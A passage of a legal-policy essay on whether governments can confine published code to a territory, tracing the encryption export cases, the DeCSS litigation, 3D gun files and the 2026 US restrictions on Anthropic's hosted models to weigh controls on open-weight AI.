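# Can States Confine Published Code to a Territory? Encryption, DVD Decryption, Gun Files and Open-Weight AI Models

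## What it means to publish code and confine it to a territory

Since the 1990s, governments have tried to stop certain computer files from crossing their borders. These include encryption software, a program that unlocks DVDs, designs for 3D-printable guns, and now AI models that anyone can download. Such files are hard to confine because once someone posts one on a server in one country, people in any other country can download a complete copy within minutes, and that copy keeps working even if the original disappears. What can a state still forbid at that point, to whom, and with what effect?

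Whether a state can confine published code depends partly on whom it can reach. An attorney general can send a letter to a company in Texas, but usually not to a stranger who copied the file abroad. In the United States, where most of the court cases arose, the free speech clause of the First Amendment may also protect a publisher whom the government can easily find. A ban may achieve little, even if the publisher obeys it, when enough copies are already in circulation.

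### Code, weights and the off switch

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as Python that other programmers can read. To run it, a computer needs a translation into machine language, called object code. The distinction matters in court because source code looks more like writing. When an appeals court found encryption source code expressive in 1999, it relied partly on the fact that programmers write it for people to read. It did not decide whether object code is also expressive. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, drew the distinction again in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling on printable guns.

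The weights of an AI model are numbers, often many billions of them, that no person writes. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly to make the model's output fit its examples better. A person who opens a file of weights sees only numbers, and the file does nothing by itself. A separate program has to load the weights into memory, turn the user's request into numbers and do the arithmetic that produces a reply. Weights are about as unreadable as object code, but they need other software to run them, as a data file does, so the old pair of categories fits them badly. The Third Circuit noticed a similar problem with gun designs, which it thought might not fit neatly into either category.

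A developer can keep a model's finished weights private or publish them. US frontier laboratories have traditionally kept theirs private, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. They run the model on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The customer never receives the weights, and the company can refuse a customer, filter the answers or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model instead offers the weights for public download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own or rented machines, and retrain it to behave differently, without the developer's knowledge.

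On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, including Americans. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, as reported in Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

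The order failed to separate foreigners from Americans, but it did stop use, because one company controlled all access to the model. If the weights had been publicly available for download for a month, the same letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but it would not have affected the copies people already had. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* states that once a developer has released an open model, neither the company nor any government can take it back. That is right, but it leaves open whether a government can punish someone for sharing the file or running it.

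### Export, publication and speech

In ordinary speech, an export is a thing that leaves the country. US law defines the term more broadly. The main rules for software are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so emailing a file abroad is an export.

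The definition also covers releases in which nothing crosses a border. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that it can happen in a demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit. For example, if an engineer in a California laboratory shows controlled source code to a colleague who has only Indian citizenship and no permanent residency elsewhere, the engineer has exported it to India. The deemed export rule doesn't cover object code, but sending object code abroad is still an export.

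Export law therefore defines territory partly in terms of people, and it also applies abroad. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, unless an exclusion applies. A German firm that forwards an American program to Egypt may need a US licence, though being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that one is required.

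The EAR do not cover published software, except for some encryption software and gun files that are ready to go into a printer or machine tool. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software is "published" when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by being posted on a public website. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020) explains that this exclusion is why most open-source programmers can ignore export licences. It also means that a firm may need a licence to send a controlled program to one foreign customer but not to publish the same program to the whole world.

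Restricting the publication of code raises three free-speech issues, which discussions of code often conflate. One is timing. A prior restraint is a rule that requires permission before publishing, or an order that forbids publishing in advance. US courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because a censor can silence a lawful speaker by delaying a decision on an application, without having to prove anything. A professor who must apply for an export licence before posting his own source code can plainly object to the requirement as a prior restraint.

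A court must first decide whether the First Amendment covers posting the file as speech. Many acts convey information without being covered. Robbing a bank can teach others how to do it, but nobody has a free speech right to rob one, an example the Third Circuit borrowed from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The Third Circuit held that code is covered only if whoever invokes the First Amendment shows that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Code whose purpose, use and intent are purely functional is not covered. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit had taken a much broader view, treating source code in general as protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

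The First Amendment covers an act that counts as speech, but a law can still validly restrict that act. Whether a particular law does so validly is a question of protection, not coverage. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech without targeting its content: the law must serve an important interest and burden no more speech than necessary. Laws often pass this test. "Code is speech", the slogan of the 1990s encryption disputes, is at best an answer about coverage, so a judge can agree with it and still uphold a ban on publishing code.

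### Publishing, copying, possession and use

A state that wants to confine a file can target four acts, which differ in how many people the state must watch and what it can hope to achieve.

When a file is first published, it becomes available to anyone. Only a rule that applies at this point can keep the number of outside copies at zero. Such a rule is also easy to enforce, because there is usually one identifiable publisher. But the objection to prior restraint is strongest here, and the rule works only if the publisher is within the state's power. Webster (2026) describes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* how much of the competition to American hosted models now comes from open releases by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Washington can do little about the first posting of a Chinese model except ask. Beijing decides whether those companies go on publishing,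 and Webster reads Chinese policy as unsettled. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

Later copying covers everything that happens to the file afterwards, including downloads, sharing and mirrors, which are public copies on other people's sites. The number of people involved grows with every copy. A state can still act against the large hosts, and it can define the offence by where the recipient is. New Jersey took the second approach in 2018, when it made it a crime to distribute printable gun code "by any means, including the Internet" to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. An open website reaches New Jersey as well as everywhere else, so such a law also governs how someone in Texas may publish. Defense Distributed, the Texas company the state was targeting, now screens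 its visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, along with everyone outside the United States.

Possession means keeping the file. It is the hardest of the four to police because a copy on a disk produces no traffic or transaction. The authorities would mostly find it while searching a device for some other reason. The 2018 New Jersey provisions did not cover possession.

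Use means encrypting a message, playing a disc, printing a gun or running a model. New Jersey regulated use too, in a separate clause of the same statute that forbids anyone without a state manufacturer's registration or licence from making a firearm on a 3D printer, wherever the design came from. Such a rule has the advantage of applying to conduct inside the territory, whatever the file's history. Its weakness is that much use is private. A large AI model is a partial exception, because serving one to many customers takes a lot of computing power, which somebody must buy or rent. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints, such as access to computing power. The argument is weaker for a small model that runs on a laptop.

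When someone says a control has failed, it helps to ask which of these acts it failed to stop. If a file is on a thousand mirrors but every law-abiding company in the country refuses to use it, the control on copying has failed while the control on use has largely held.

### The disputes and the positions people draw from them

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting the software online as export. Two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued for the right to publish their source code without a licence. In 1999, a program called DeCSS, which removes the copy protection on DVDs, spread over the internet. Film studios sued a publisher who had posted it, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban on posting it. In 2013, Defense Distributed put a design for a printable pistol online. In February 2026, the Third Circuit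 threw out the company's challenge to New Jersey's law on such files because the company had not explained in its complaint what, if anything, the files communicate.

People have drawn four views about territorial control from this history:

- **Publication ends control.** Once a file is public, copies spread faster than any order can follow, and the state should stop pretending that it can call them back.
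- **A state can regulate working code as it regulates other tools.** Code that makes a machine do something is open to regulation for what it does, even if it also expresses ideas.
- **A publisher can limit a release by country.** Download checks and licence terms can offer a file to some places and withhold it from others, and the law can require them.
- **States should control use instead of files.** Since copies will circulate anyway, the better targets are the people and companies that run the code, and the computers on which they run it.

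A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone may think that a court would uphold a ban on posting a certain model and also that the ban would not remove any copies from the internet, because whether a ban is lawful is a separate question from whether it works. The sharper disagreements are about facts that can partly be found in the old cases, such as whether checking a user's country stops anyone determined to get past the check, and how often a state can find out who is running which code.

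Whether confinement succeeds also depends on what the government wants. If it wants to keep a file from a foreign intelligence service, one leaked copy is a complete failure. A government that only wants its own banks and hospitals not to use a foreign model can tolerate any number of copies, as long as the banks and hospitals comply.

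## Encryption export cases and the view that publication ends control

People who believe that publication ends control usually have encryption in mind. In the early 1990s, the US government classed encryption software with tanks and body armour, and Americans needed a licence to send it abroad. The code spread around the world anyway, and three Americans sued over their right to publish it. From January 2000, Americans could post encryption source code on a public website after sending the government one email.

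The practical argument for this view is that a licence rule for published code binds only the people who obey it, while foreigners get the code anyway. The legal argument is that courts will strike down such a rule because code is speech. The encryption cases support the practical argument much better than the legal one.

### How encryption became a munition

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate goods as "defense articles" and control their export. The State Department lists them in the US Munitions List, part of its International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In the 1990s the list included tanks, half-tracks, radar and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). A program with that capability qualified even if it had no military purpose.

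The United States controlled encryption exports because it intercepts foreign communications for intelligence, and officials feared that good encryption would make this harder. Textbooks already explained the methods, so officials sought to reduce and delay the spread of strong encryption products abroad rather than keep the methods secret. A single leaked copy would not defeat that aim.

The rules applied to academics as well as arms companies. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had to register as an arms dealer and apply for a licence to publish an algorithm, according to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented him.

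In December 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) put the change into effect with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. Posting encryption software online counted as an export unless the publisher took adequate precautions against foreign downloads, for instance by making visitors fill in a form.

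The Commerce Department normally exempted publicly available software from export controls, along with software that foreigners could already get elsewhere, but it denied both exemptions to encryption software. The officials who wrote the rules therefore knew the argument that publication ends control and rejected it in advance.

### PGP as a program and as a book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program he had written to encrypt email and files. Copies soon turned up abroad, and federal investigators looked into whether he had broken the export rules. A footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes him as the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported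 anything.

The investigation could not retrieve any copies of PGP, but it kept the program's author under threat of prosecution for years, and other programmers almost certainly noticed.

inno3's *Open and controlled* (2026) describes how MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. The State Department had already decided that it did not control a printed book of encryption code, even though it controlled the same code on a disk, so anyone could lawfully send the pages abroad. In 1997, European volunteers scanned the printed source of a later version, turned the images back into text with character-recognition software, corrected the errors and compiled the result. This gave them working files that an American would have needed a licence to email to them.

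This episode supports the practical claim better than any other, because all of the code crossed the border without anyone breaking the law. It is weaker evidence about the Constitution. inno3, a French open-source consultancy, attributes the book's exemption to the First Amendment, but no court had ruled on that, and the exemption was the government's own policy. When Commerce wrote it into its rules in 1996, it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer, so officials already knew about the gap.

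### Karn: a lawful book and an unlawful disk

Phil Karn, a network engineer, set out to make the government defend treating printed code differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints source code for several ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. In March he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department answered that the diskette was a defense article. Karn (2000) joked in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that the government had long believed only Americans could write C code and had now apparently decided that foreigners couldn't type. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

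Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Karn could not challenge the classification as arbitrary because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the President puts on the Munitions List. On the constitutional claims, Richey assumed, without deciding, that the source code on the disk was speech. He applied the form of intermediate scrutiny that the Supreme Court had used in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. He found that the government met this test because its interest in foreign intelligence was important and unrelated to the ideas the code expressed.

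Karn objected that the ciphers were already widely available in other countries, through the internet and other sources. Richey declined to weigh this objection. The President had judged that the spread of encryption products would harm the country, and that judgment stood "despite the availability of cryptographic software through the Internet". Richey considered it enough that the restriction would leave foreign intelligence targets with fewer such products. He also found the distinction between book and disk rational, because Karn had conceded that encrypting something with the printed code took more time and effort than with the disk.

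*Karn* is the encryption case that most challenges the view that publication ends control. The judge heard the argument that controlling the code was futile because any foreigner could buy it in a bookshop, and held that this made no legal difference. On this reasoning, a state may impose a control that only makes code harder to obtain, and a court will not ask how much harder.

No appeals court reviewed that reasoning. Control over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department while Karn's appeal was pending, and the case went back to the trial court to be reconsidered under the new rules. After the government relaxed those rules in 2000, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. He admitted that this was less satisfying than winning, but wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

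### Bernstein: a victory that the court withdrew

Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, partly to make a point about the export regulations, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns an input into a fixed-size output from which nobody can practically recover the input. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so the program couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one.

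The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the source code, a set of instructions in English, and even the academic paper that explained the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel then ruled for him under the State Department's rules and again under the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one.

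The panel found source code expressive because cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. That finding produced the slogan about code and speech, but it only allowed Bernstein to challenge the licensing system under the First Amendment. He won because of how the system worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and they had no more specific criteria to follow. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral. An applicant who lost could not go to court. Commerce's system therefore lacked the short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge that the Supreme Court had required of licensing systems for speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case.

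A licensing law with clear criteria, short deadlines and judicial review would have met those objections. It might still have failed on other grounds, because the judges expressly left open how strictly they would examine the restrictions themselves. They also observed that a government can sometimes justify a prior restraint by proving that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. The government had not argued this about Snuffle, but it might well do so about a future AI model.

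The panel said the government could not defend the rules on the ground that they cut Bernstein off only from foreigners, because the right at stake was his right to speak, not a foreigner's right to listen. The rules also limited what he could tell other Americans, because they treated publication on an open website as an export. If other courts agree, an American publisher keeps his First Amendment claim even when the government is concerned only with readers abroad.

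Support for the majority opinion was weaker than the vote suggests. Judge Myron Bright joined it but wrote separately that encryption source code also controls computers, and that "in that regard" the First Amendment does not protect it. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, compared encryption code to a building tool and thought that most people who want it intend to use it, not discuss it. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

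Bernstein never benefited from the ruling. The courts had suspended Patel's injunction while the government appealed. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999), withdrew the May opinion, so it was no longer binding. The government changed the regulations before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the judges sent the case back to Patel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

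Bernstein continued his suit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer said that the government would not enforce them against cryptographers working together at conferences, according to a press release that McCullagh (2002) forwarded to his mailing list in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the suit in 2003 without deciding whether the current regulations were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if the government made a concrete threat, and Bernstein (2003) promised to do so in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*.

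### Junger: a ruling that stood but settled little

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work, and he worried that the export rules might stop him admitting foreign students to the class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. The department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but he would need a licence to export the chapter electronically if it contained controlled software.

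Junger did not apply for an export license. He sued, and in 1998 a district court ruled against him because it thought people mostly export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000 in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*. The judges reasoned that programmers communicate through source code as musicians do through scores, even though most people can't read either. They held that the First Amendment covers source code, and that what the code can do affects how much protection it receives.

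The argument from futility finally carries some legal weight on the question of protection. The Sixth Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, said that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will relieve them "in a direct and material way". If a strong cipher were already on a dozen foreign websites, government lawyers would have to explain what the government prevents by making an Ohio law professor apply for a licence to post it. Judge Richey had refused to ask them that question.

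The Sixth Circuit left open whether the government may control the export of source code. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. They sent the case back because the regulations had changed in the meantime. Junger then settled rather than risk the victory he had. In a comment in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he still called the new rules "constitutionally questionable". His case remains a precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, establishing that the First Amendment applies to source code.

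### The 2000 rule and what brought it about

The rules at issue in all three suits changed on January 14, 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let anyone export publicly available encryption source code without a licence or prior review, provided that nobody had to agree to pay a fee or royalty for selling products made with it. Code that did carry such a fee got similar treatment under a separate provision. The exporter had to email the Bureau the code's web address, or send it a copy, by the time of export, but did not have to wait for a reply. Later users of the code did not have to notify anyone. Since 2021 the government has required this notice only when the code uses non-standard cryptography.

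The Bureau stopped trying to control anonymous foreign downloads but kept its control over exports to known recipients. The US still embargoed seven states, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and anyone there with an internet connection could download a file from an open website. The Bureau decided that posting source code where anyone could download it did not, by itself, amount to knowing of a prohibited export, and it did not require publishers of such code to screen their visitors. An American who knowingly sent the same code to a customer in Tehran would still have broken the law.

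*Bernstein* is a more likely cause of the exception than *Junger*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2000, three months after the rule took effect. inno3 credits both cases, writing that they led judges to recognise code as expression, "forcing" the Commerce Department to create the exception. The White House announced its new encryption policy on September 16, 1999, four months after losing *Bernstein* before the Ninth Circuit panel and two weeks before the court withdrew that opinion. Officials therefore planned the policy while the ruling still stood, though its future was uncertain. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a commentary published that May, said that the ruling would force a complete rethink if it remained the law, and called this "a huge 'if'".

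When the Bureau of Export Administration explained the rule, it cited law enforcement, national security, privacy and electronic commerce, and said that American companies would gain new opportunities to sell abroad. It did not mention the lawsuits, but that proves little, since governments seldom say they are changing a rule for fear of losing in court. There is good evidence of commercial pressure, however. In 1997, RSA Data Security, an encryption company, and others told the Ninth Circuit that the controls encouraged people to build good encryption software outside the United States, according to EFF's archive of the case. The law firm Steptoe and Johnson (2000) reported in a January newsletter that the Bureau had shown selected industry groups a revised draft of the rule, which relaxed the limits on source code further. IBM, Microsoft, Sun and Hewlett-Packard were among the companies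 that sent the Bureau comments.

Foreign competition also influenced the rule. The Bureau promised that if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members and other named countries, the United States would make sure its own exporters were not at a disadvantage. The rule also made changes the United States had agreed to in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls.

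Trade probably explains the rule's breadth, since most of it dealt with commercial products, which the three suits hardly touched. Litigation may explain why the rule required notice instead of review for published source code, though the Bureau said it wanted to take account of how open-source programmers work. No available document from the time shows that the government relaxed the rule because it expected to lose in court.

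### The argument returns in 2026

EFF returned to this history after the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It recalled its own challenge to the encryption controls under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", and said the courts had recognised software as a way of conveying ideas and know-how. EFF conceded that AI models raise new questions, but argued that restricting access to them raises the same constitutional concerns. It considered export controls especially easy to abuse, and especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards.

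EFF also argued that the controls would do little against attackers, because other companies' models had similar abilities to find and exploit software flaws and the government had not restricted those models. The controls would also keep the best tools from people who repair flaws. EFF accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules.

The comparison with *Bernstein* is strongest on official discretion, because an order that singles out one company's models without published criteria resembles the open-ended licensing power that troubled the Ninth Circuit panel. The comparison is weaker on speech, because Bernstein wanted to publish four pages he had written himself, while the June order concerned access to a hosted service. EFF's older position, that the government should not restrict the publication of unclassified software, fits a developer who wants to release weights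 much more closely than it fits a company selling access. The June controls ended because the Commerce Department lifted them, not because of a court judgment.

EFF's summary of the 1990s also overstates how complete the legal victory was. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it. He thinks that, even on its own terms, the opinion established only that writing something as code does not stop it from being speech. The Third Circuit took a similarly narrow view in its 2026 ruling on gun files.

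### How much control the government gave up

Junger wrote that when someone challenged the limits on publishing software, the government would say it had no intention of enforcing the law as written, and would then get the case dismissed as moot. Its lawyers may have expected to lose, but they also had some reason for confidence, since they had beaten both Karn and Junger in the trial courts. The tactic kept the Supreme Court and every court of appeals from issuing a final judgment that the encryption controls were unconstitutional.

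In its 2000 rule, Commerce kept published encryption code under the export regulations but created a licence exception that allows its export on certain conditions. Commerce can narrow that exception through another regulation, subject to any limits the courts impose. Zeitouni (2022) argues in *Milling the F/LOSS* that by exempting publicly available software so broadly, American regulators have in effect labelled it harmless to national security, whatever a particular program can do. That is a policy judgment, which a government could revise if it came to fear a certain kind of published AI model.

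Someone who releases model weights would have further difficulty relying on these precedents, because all three plaintiffs were defending source code, which programmers read. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain methods and check each other's work. Rozenshtein argues that this reasoning does not cover weights, because even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at them.

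The practical claim holds in a more modest form, since publication ended control over copies of the code well before it ended control over the people who might have made more of them. By the mid-1990s the controls were plainly not keeping strong encryption inside the United States. The code on Karn's disputed diskette had been on foreign websites for years while American officials still refused to let him export it. Yet the controls still restrained Americans who could not risk ignoring them. Junger kept his programs off his website, and the Ninth Circuit panel found ample evidence that cryptographers were censoring themselves for fear of the licensing officials. Companies had more to lose than professors, and some sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad.

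American officials were also trying to control something unusually easy to reproduce. A competent foreign programmer could read a description of a cipher and write the code for it. Nobody can rebuild a large model's weights from a description, and printing them would be impractical. A fairly small model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill more than five million pages of 5,000 characters in hexadecimal. A foreign laboratory that cannot obtain the file has to pay for its own training run or use a rival model. A government therefore has more to gain from stopping the first release of a model than it had from stopping Snuffle, provided that no comparable model is already available elsewhere. Once the developer has posted the weights, that advantage is gone, because they are as easy to copy as PGP.

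## DVD decryption cases and the view that working code can be regulated

The encryption rules required people to ask an official for permission before publishing. Congress took a different approach in the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which banned people from distributing programs that break the digital locks on films and other copyrighted works, and left judges to decide whether someone had violated the ban. Two years later, film studios sued a magazine publisher under the law for posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The courts agreed with him that code can be speech but still barred him from posting DeCSS.

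That ruling is the strongest precedent for the view that a state can regulate working code as it regulates other tools. The film industry lost in other courts. California's highest court would not let it sue a Texas resident, another California court dissolved an injunction because the secret was already public, and Norwegian courts twice acquitted the teenager who had helped write the program.

### What DeCSS did

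Studios began selling films on DVD in 1997 and encrypted them with the Content Scramble System (CSS). A player needed secret keys to decrypt a disc. Manufacturers got the keys under a licence that required them to keep the keys confidential and to build players that would not copy films. In 1999 nobody sold a licensed player for Linux, a free operating system, so Linux users could not watch their own DVDs on their computers.

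Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed software DVD player to find its decryption method and keys. They used these to write DeCSS, which decrypted a disc and saved the film as an ordinary file that the user could play or copy. Johansen posted the object code in October 1999, and source code appeared online about three weeks later. He said he wanted to play films on Linux, although DeCSS ran only on Windows. He explained that Linux could not yet read the file system on DVDs, so a Windows computer had to decrypt the disc first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000).

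Eric Corley publishes *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine about weaknesses in computer security. In November 1999 he put an article about DeCSS on the magazine's website, with the source and object code at the end. He later testified that his readers expected to see the evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him in January 2000.

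### Why a New York judge banned it

One provision of the DMCA forbids people to get around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Another forbids them to make, import, offer to the public or "otherwise traffic in" a tool designed mainly for that purpose. The studios sued Corley under the second provision, so they did not have to prove that he or anyone else had copied a film.

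The studios admitted that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a particular film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Their expert had traded a pirated copy of *Sleepless in Seattle* for one of *The Matrix* with a stranger in a chat room, which took about six hours. An industry investigator had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs, and advertisements for decrypted films had multiplied in late 1999. Judge Lewis Kaplan thought the studios could have made a better case, but he found a threat of harm, which was all he needed to issue an injunction.

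Kaplan accepted that code expresses ideas, but he said it can still be regulated, just as an assassin's political motive does not excuse the killing. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because an assassin kills someone, whereas a posted program unlocks nothing until someone else chooses to run it. Critics had argued that when judges call code "functional", they are holding the publisher responsible for what other people may do with it.

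Kaplan agreed with that description but thought the link between publication and harm was close enough. A copyright owner could once trace pirated books back to a printing press and shut it down. But anyone who received DeCSS could decrypt films and pass on perfect copies of both the films and the program. He concluded that the law had to restrict distribution because acting against each use would come too late. People who believe that publication ends control also argue from how quickly copies spread, but Kaplan took this as a reason to intervene earlier.

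### The appeal and what it decided about code

Corley appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld the ban, but first it took a broad view of what counts as speech. It reasoned that a program's instructions to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, and that its instructions to a user may or may not be. But a programmer who reads another programmer's code learns something from it, so the First Amendment covers that exchange.

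The judges treated object code as speech, as well as source code, because experienced programmers can sometimes read it and a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel. Orin Kerr had objected that this reasoning would make almost any object speech, since handing someone a padlock is a good way to show how it works. The judges replied that code, unlike a padlock, uses a notation people can read. They accepted that their reasoning would bring many programs, perhaps most, under the First Amendment.

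Corley's lawyers argued that the First Amendment should not only cover a program but protect it as fully as a recipe or a blueprint, which also gives instructions. The judges disagreed, because a recipe produces nothing until a cook has read it, understood it and decided to follow it, whereas a person can run DeCSS with a click, without understanding the code. The judges therefore treated the program as having an expressive part and a working part, and held that the DMCA targeted only the working part. They compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys for jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

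Because the law did not target ideas, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny. They found that preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was a substantial interest, and that the ban did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method, so the government did not have to limit itself to punishing people who unlocked discs unlawfully. Corley had also not suggested any way to share the ideas in the DeCSS code worldwide without distributing the working program.

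This step makes the precedent very useful to governments. If a program works as soon as someone runs it, its author can rarely publish the code without also supplying the tool, so a ban on the tool will nearly always remove the speech too. The judges admitted they had to choose between "two unattractive alternatives", impairing some communication or tolerating some decryption, and said such policy choices belonged to Congress.

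The ban also burdened people who wanted to use films lawfully, such as a critic or a student who needed a short clip. The judges answered that such a person could film the screen with a camcorder. US law allows some copying for purposes like criticism, but the judges said nobody had ever held that this right guarantees a copy in the best format.

*Corley* is easier to reconcile with *Bernstein* than the two results suggest. Bernstein challenged a licensing system, whereas Corley needed no official's approval to publish his article. The studios had to prove in court that he had broken a law that stated the test for a violation, and he received a full trial before the permanent injunction. A legislature that wants to restrict published code can therefore avoid much of what troubled the *Bernstein* panel by writing a general ban and leaving judges to apply it.

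*Corley* is harder to reconcile with *Junger*, which required the government to show that its rule would actually help. The Second Circuit said the ban on posting "plainly serves" the government's interest, but did not examine how much removing DeCSS from one website would help when hundreds of others offered it.

### The ban on linking to copies

Kaplan first ordered Corley to stop posting DeCSS in January 2000. Corley obeyed, but he kept a list of links to other sites that had it, and urged readers "all throughout the world" to post more copies. By July the list had nearly five hundred entries. The studios asked Kaplan to ban the links too, and he did after the trial.

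He reasoned that banning links to American sites would achieve relatively little, because the studios could sue those sites directly. Banning links to foreign sites mattered more, because the DMCA might not cover those sites and the studios might be unable to sue them in the United States. An American judge might have no power to make a foreign publisher remove a file, but he could stop an American from directing people to it.

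Kaplan recognised that people would be afraid to link to anything if they were liable for whatever the other site contained. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence of three things:

- the person knew that the forbidden program was on the linked site;
- the person knew that it was unlawful to offer the program;
- the person created or kept the link in order to spread it.

A newspaper that linked to a site only to report on the dispute would not meet the third condition. Corley clearly met it, since he had told readers what the links were for.

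On appeal, Corley's lawyers compared his list to a newspaper that prints the addresses of bookshops selling obscene books. The judges rejected the comparison because a court can close a bookshop before it has sold many books, whereas a link makes a file available worldwide at once. They upheld the linking ban but left open whether the First Amendment requires a test as strict as Kaplan's. The order stopped Corley from directing people to the foreign copies, but anyone in New York could still download one.

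### A poster in Texas and a court in California

The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, had sued in California in December 1999. Its complaint named 21 people, including Matthew Pavlovich, and added 500 unnamed defendants. The association argued under trade secret law that DeCSS contained confidential information that its creators had obtained improperly.

Pavlovich had led a project to improve DVD support on Linux while he was a student in Indiana, and the source code of DeCSS had appeared on the project's website. By the time of the suit he lived in Texas, and he had never lived, worked or done business in California. The association argued that he could be sued there because he knew his posting would harm the film and computer industries, and because the film industry is widely known to be based in California.

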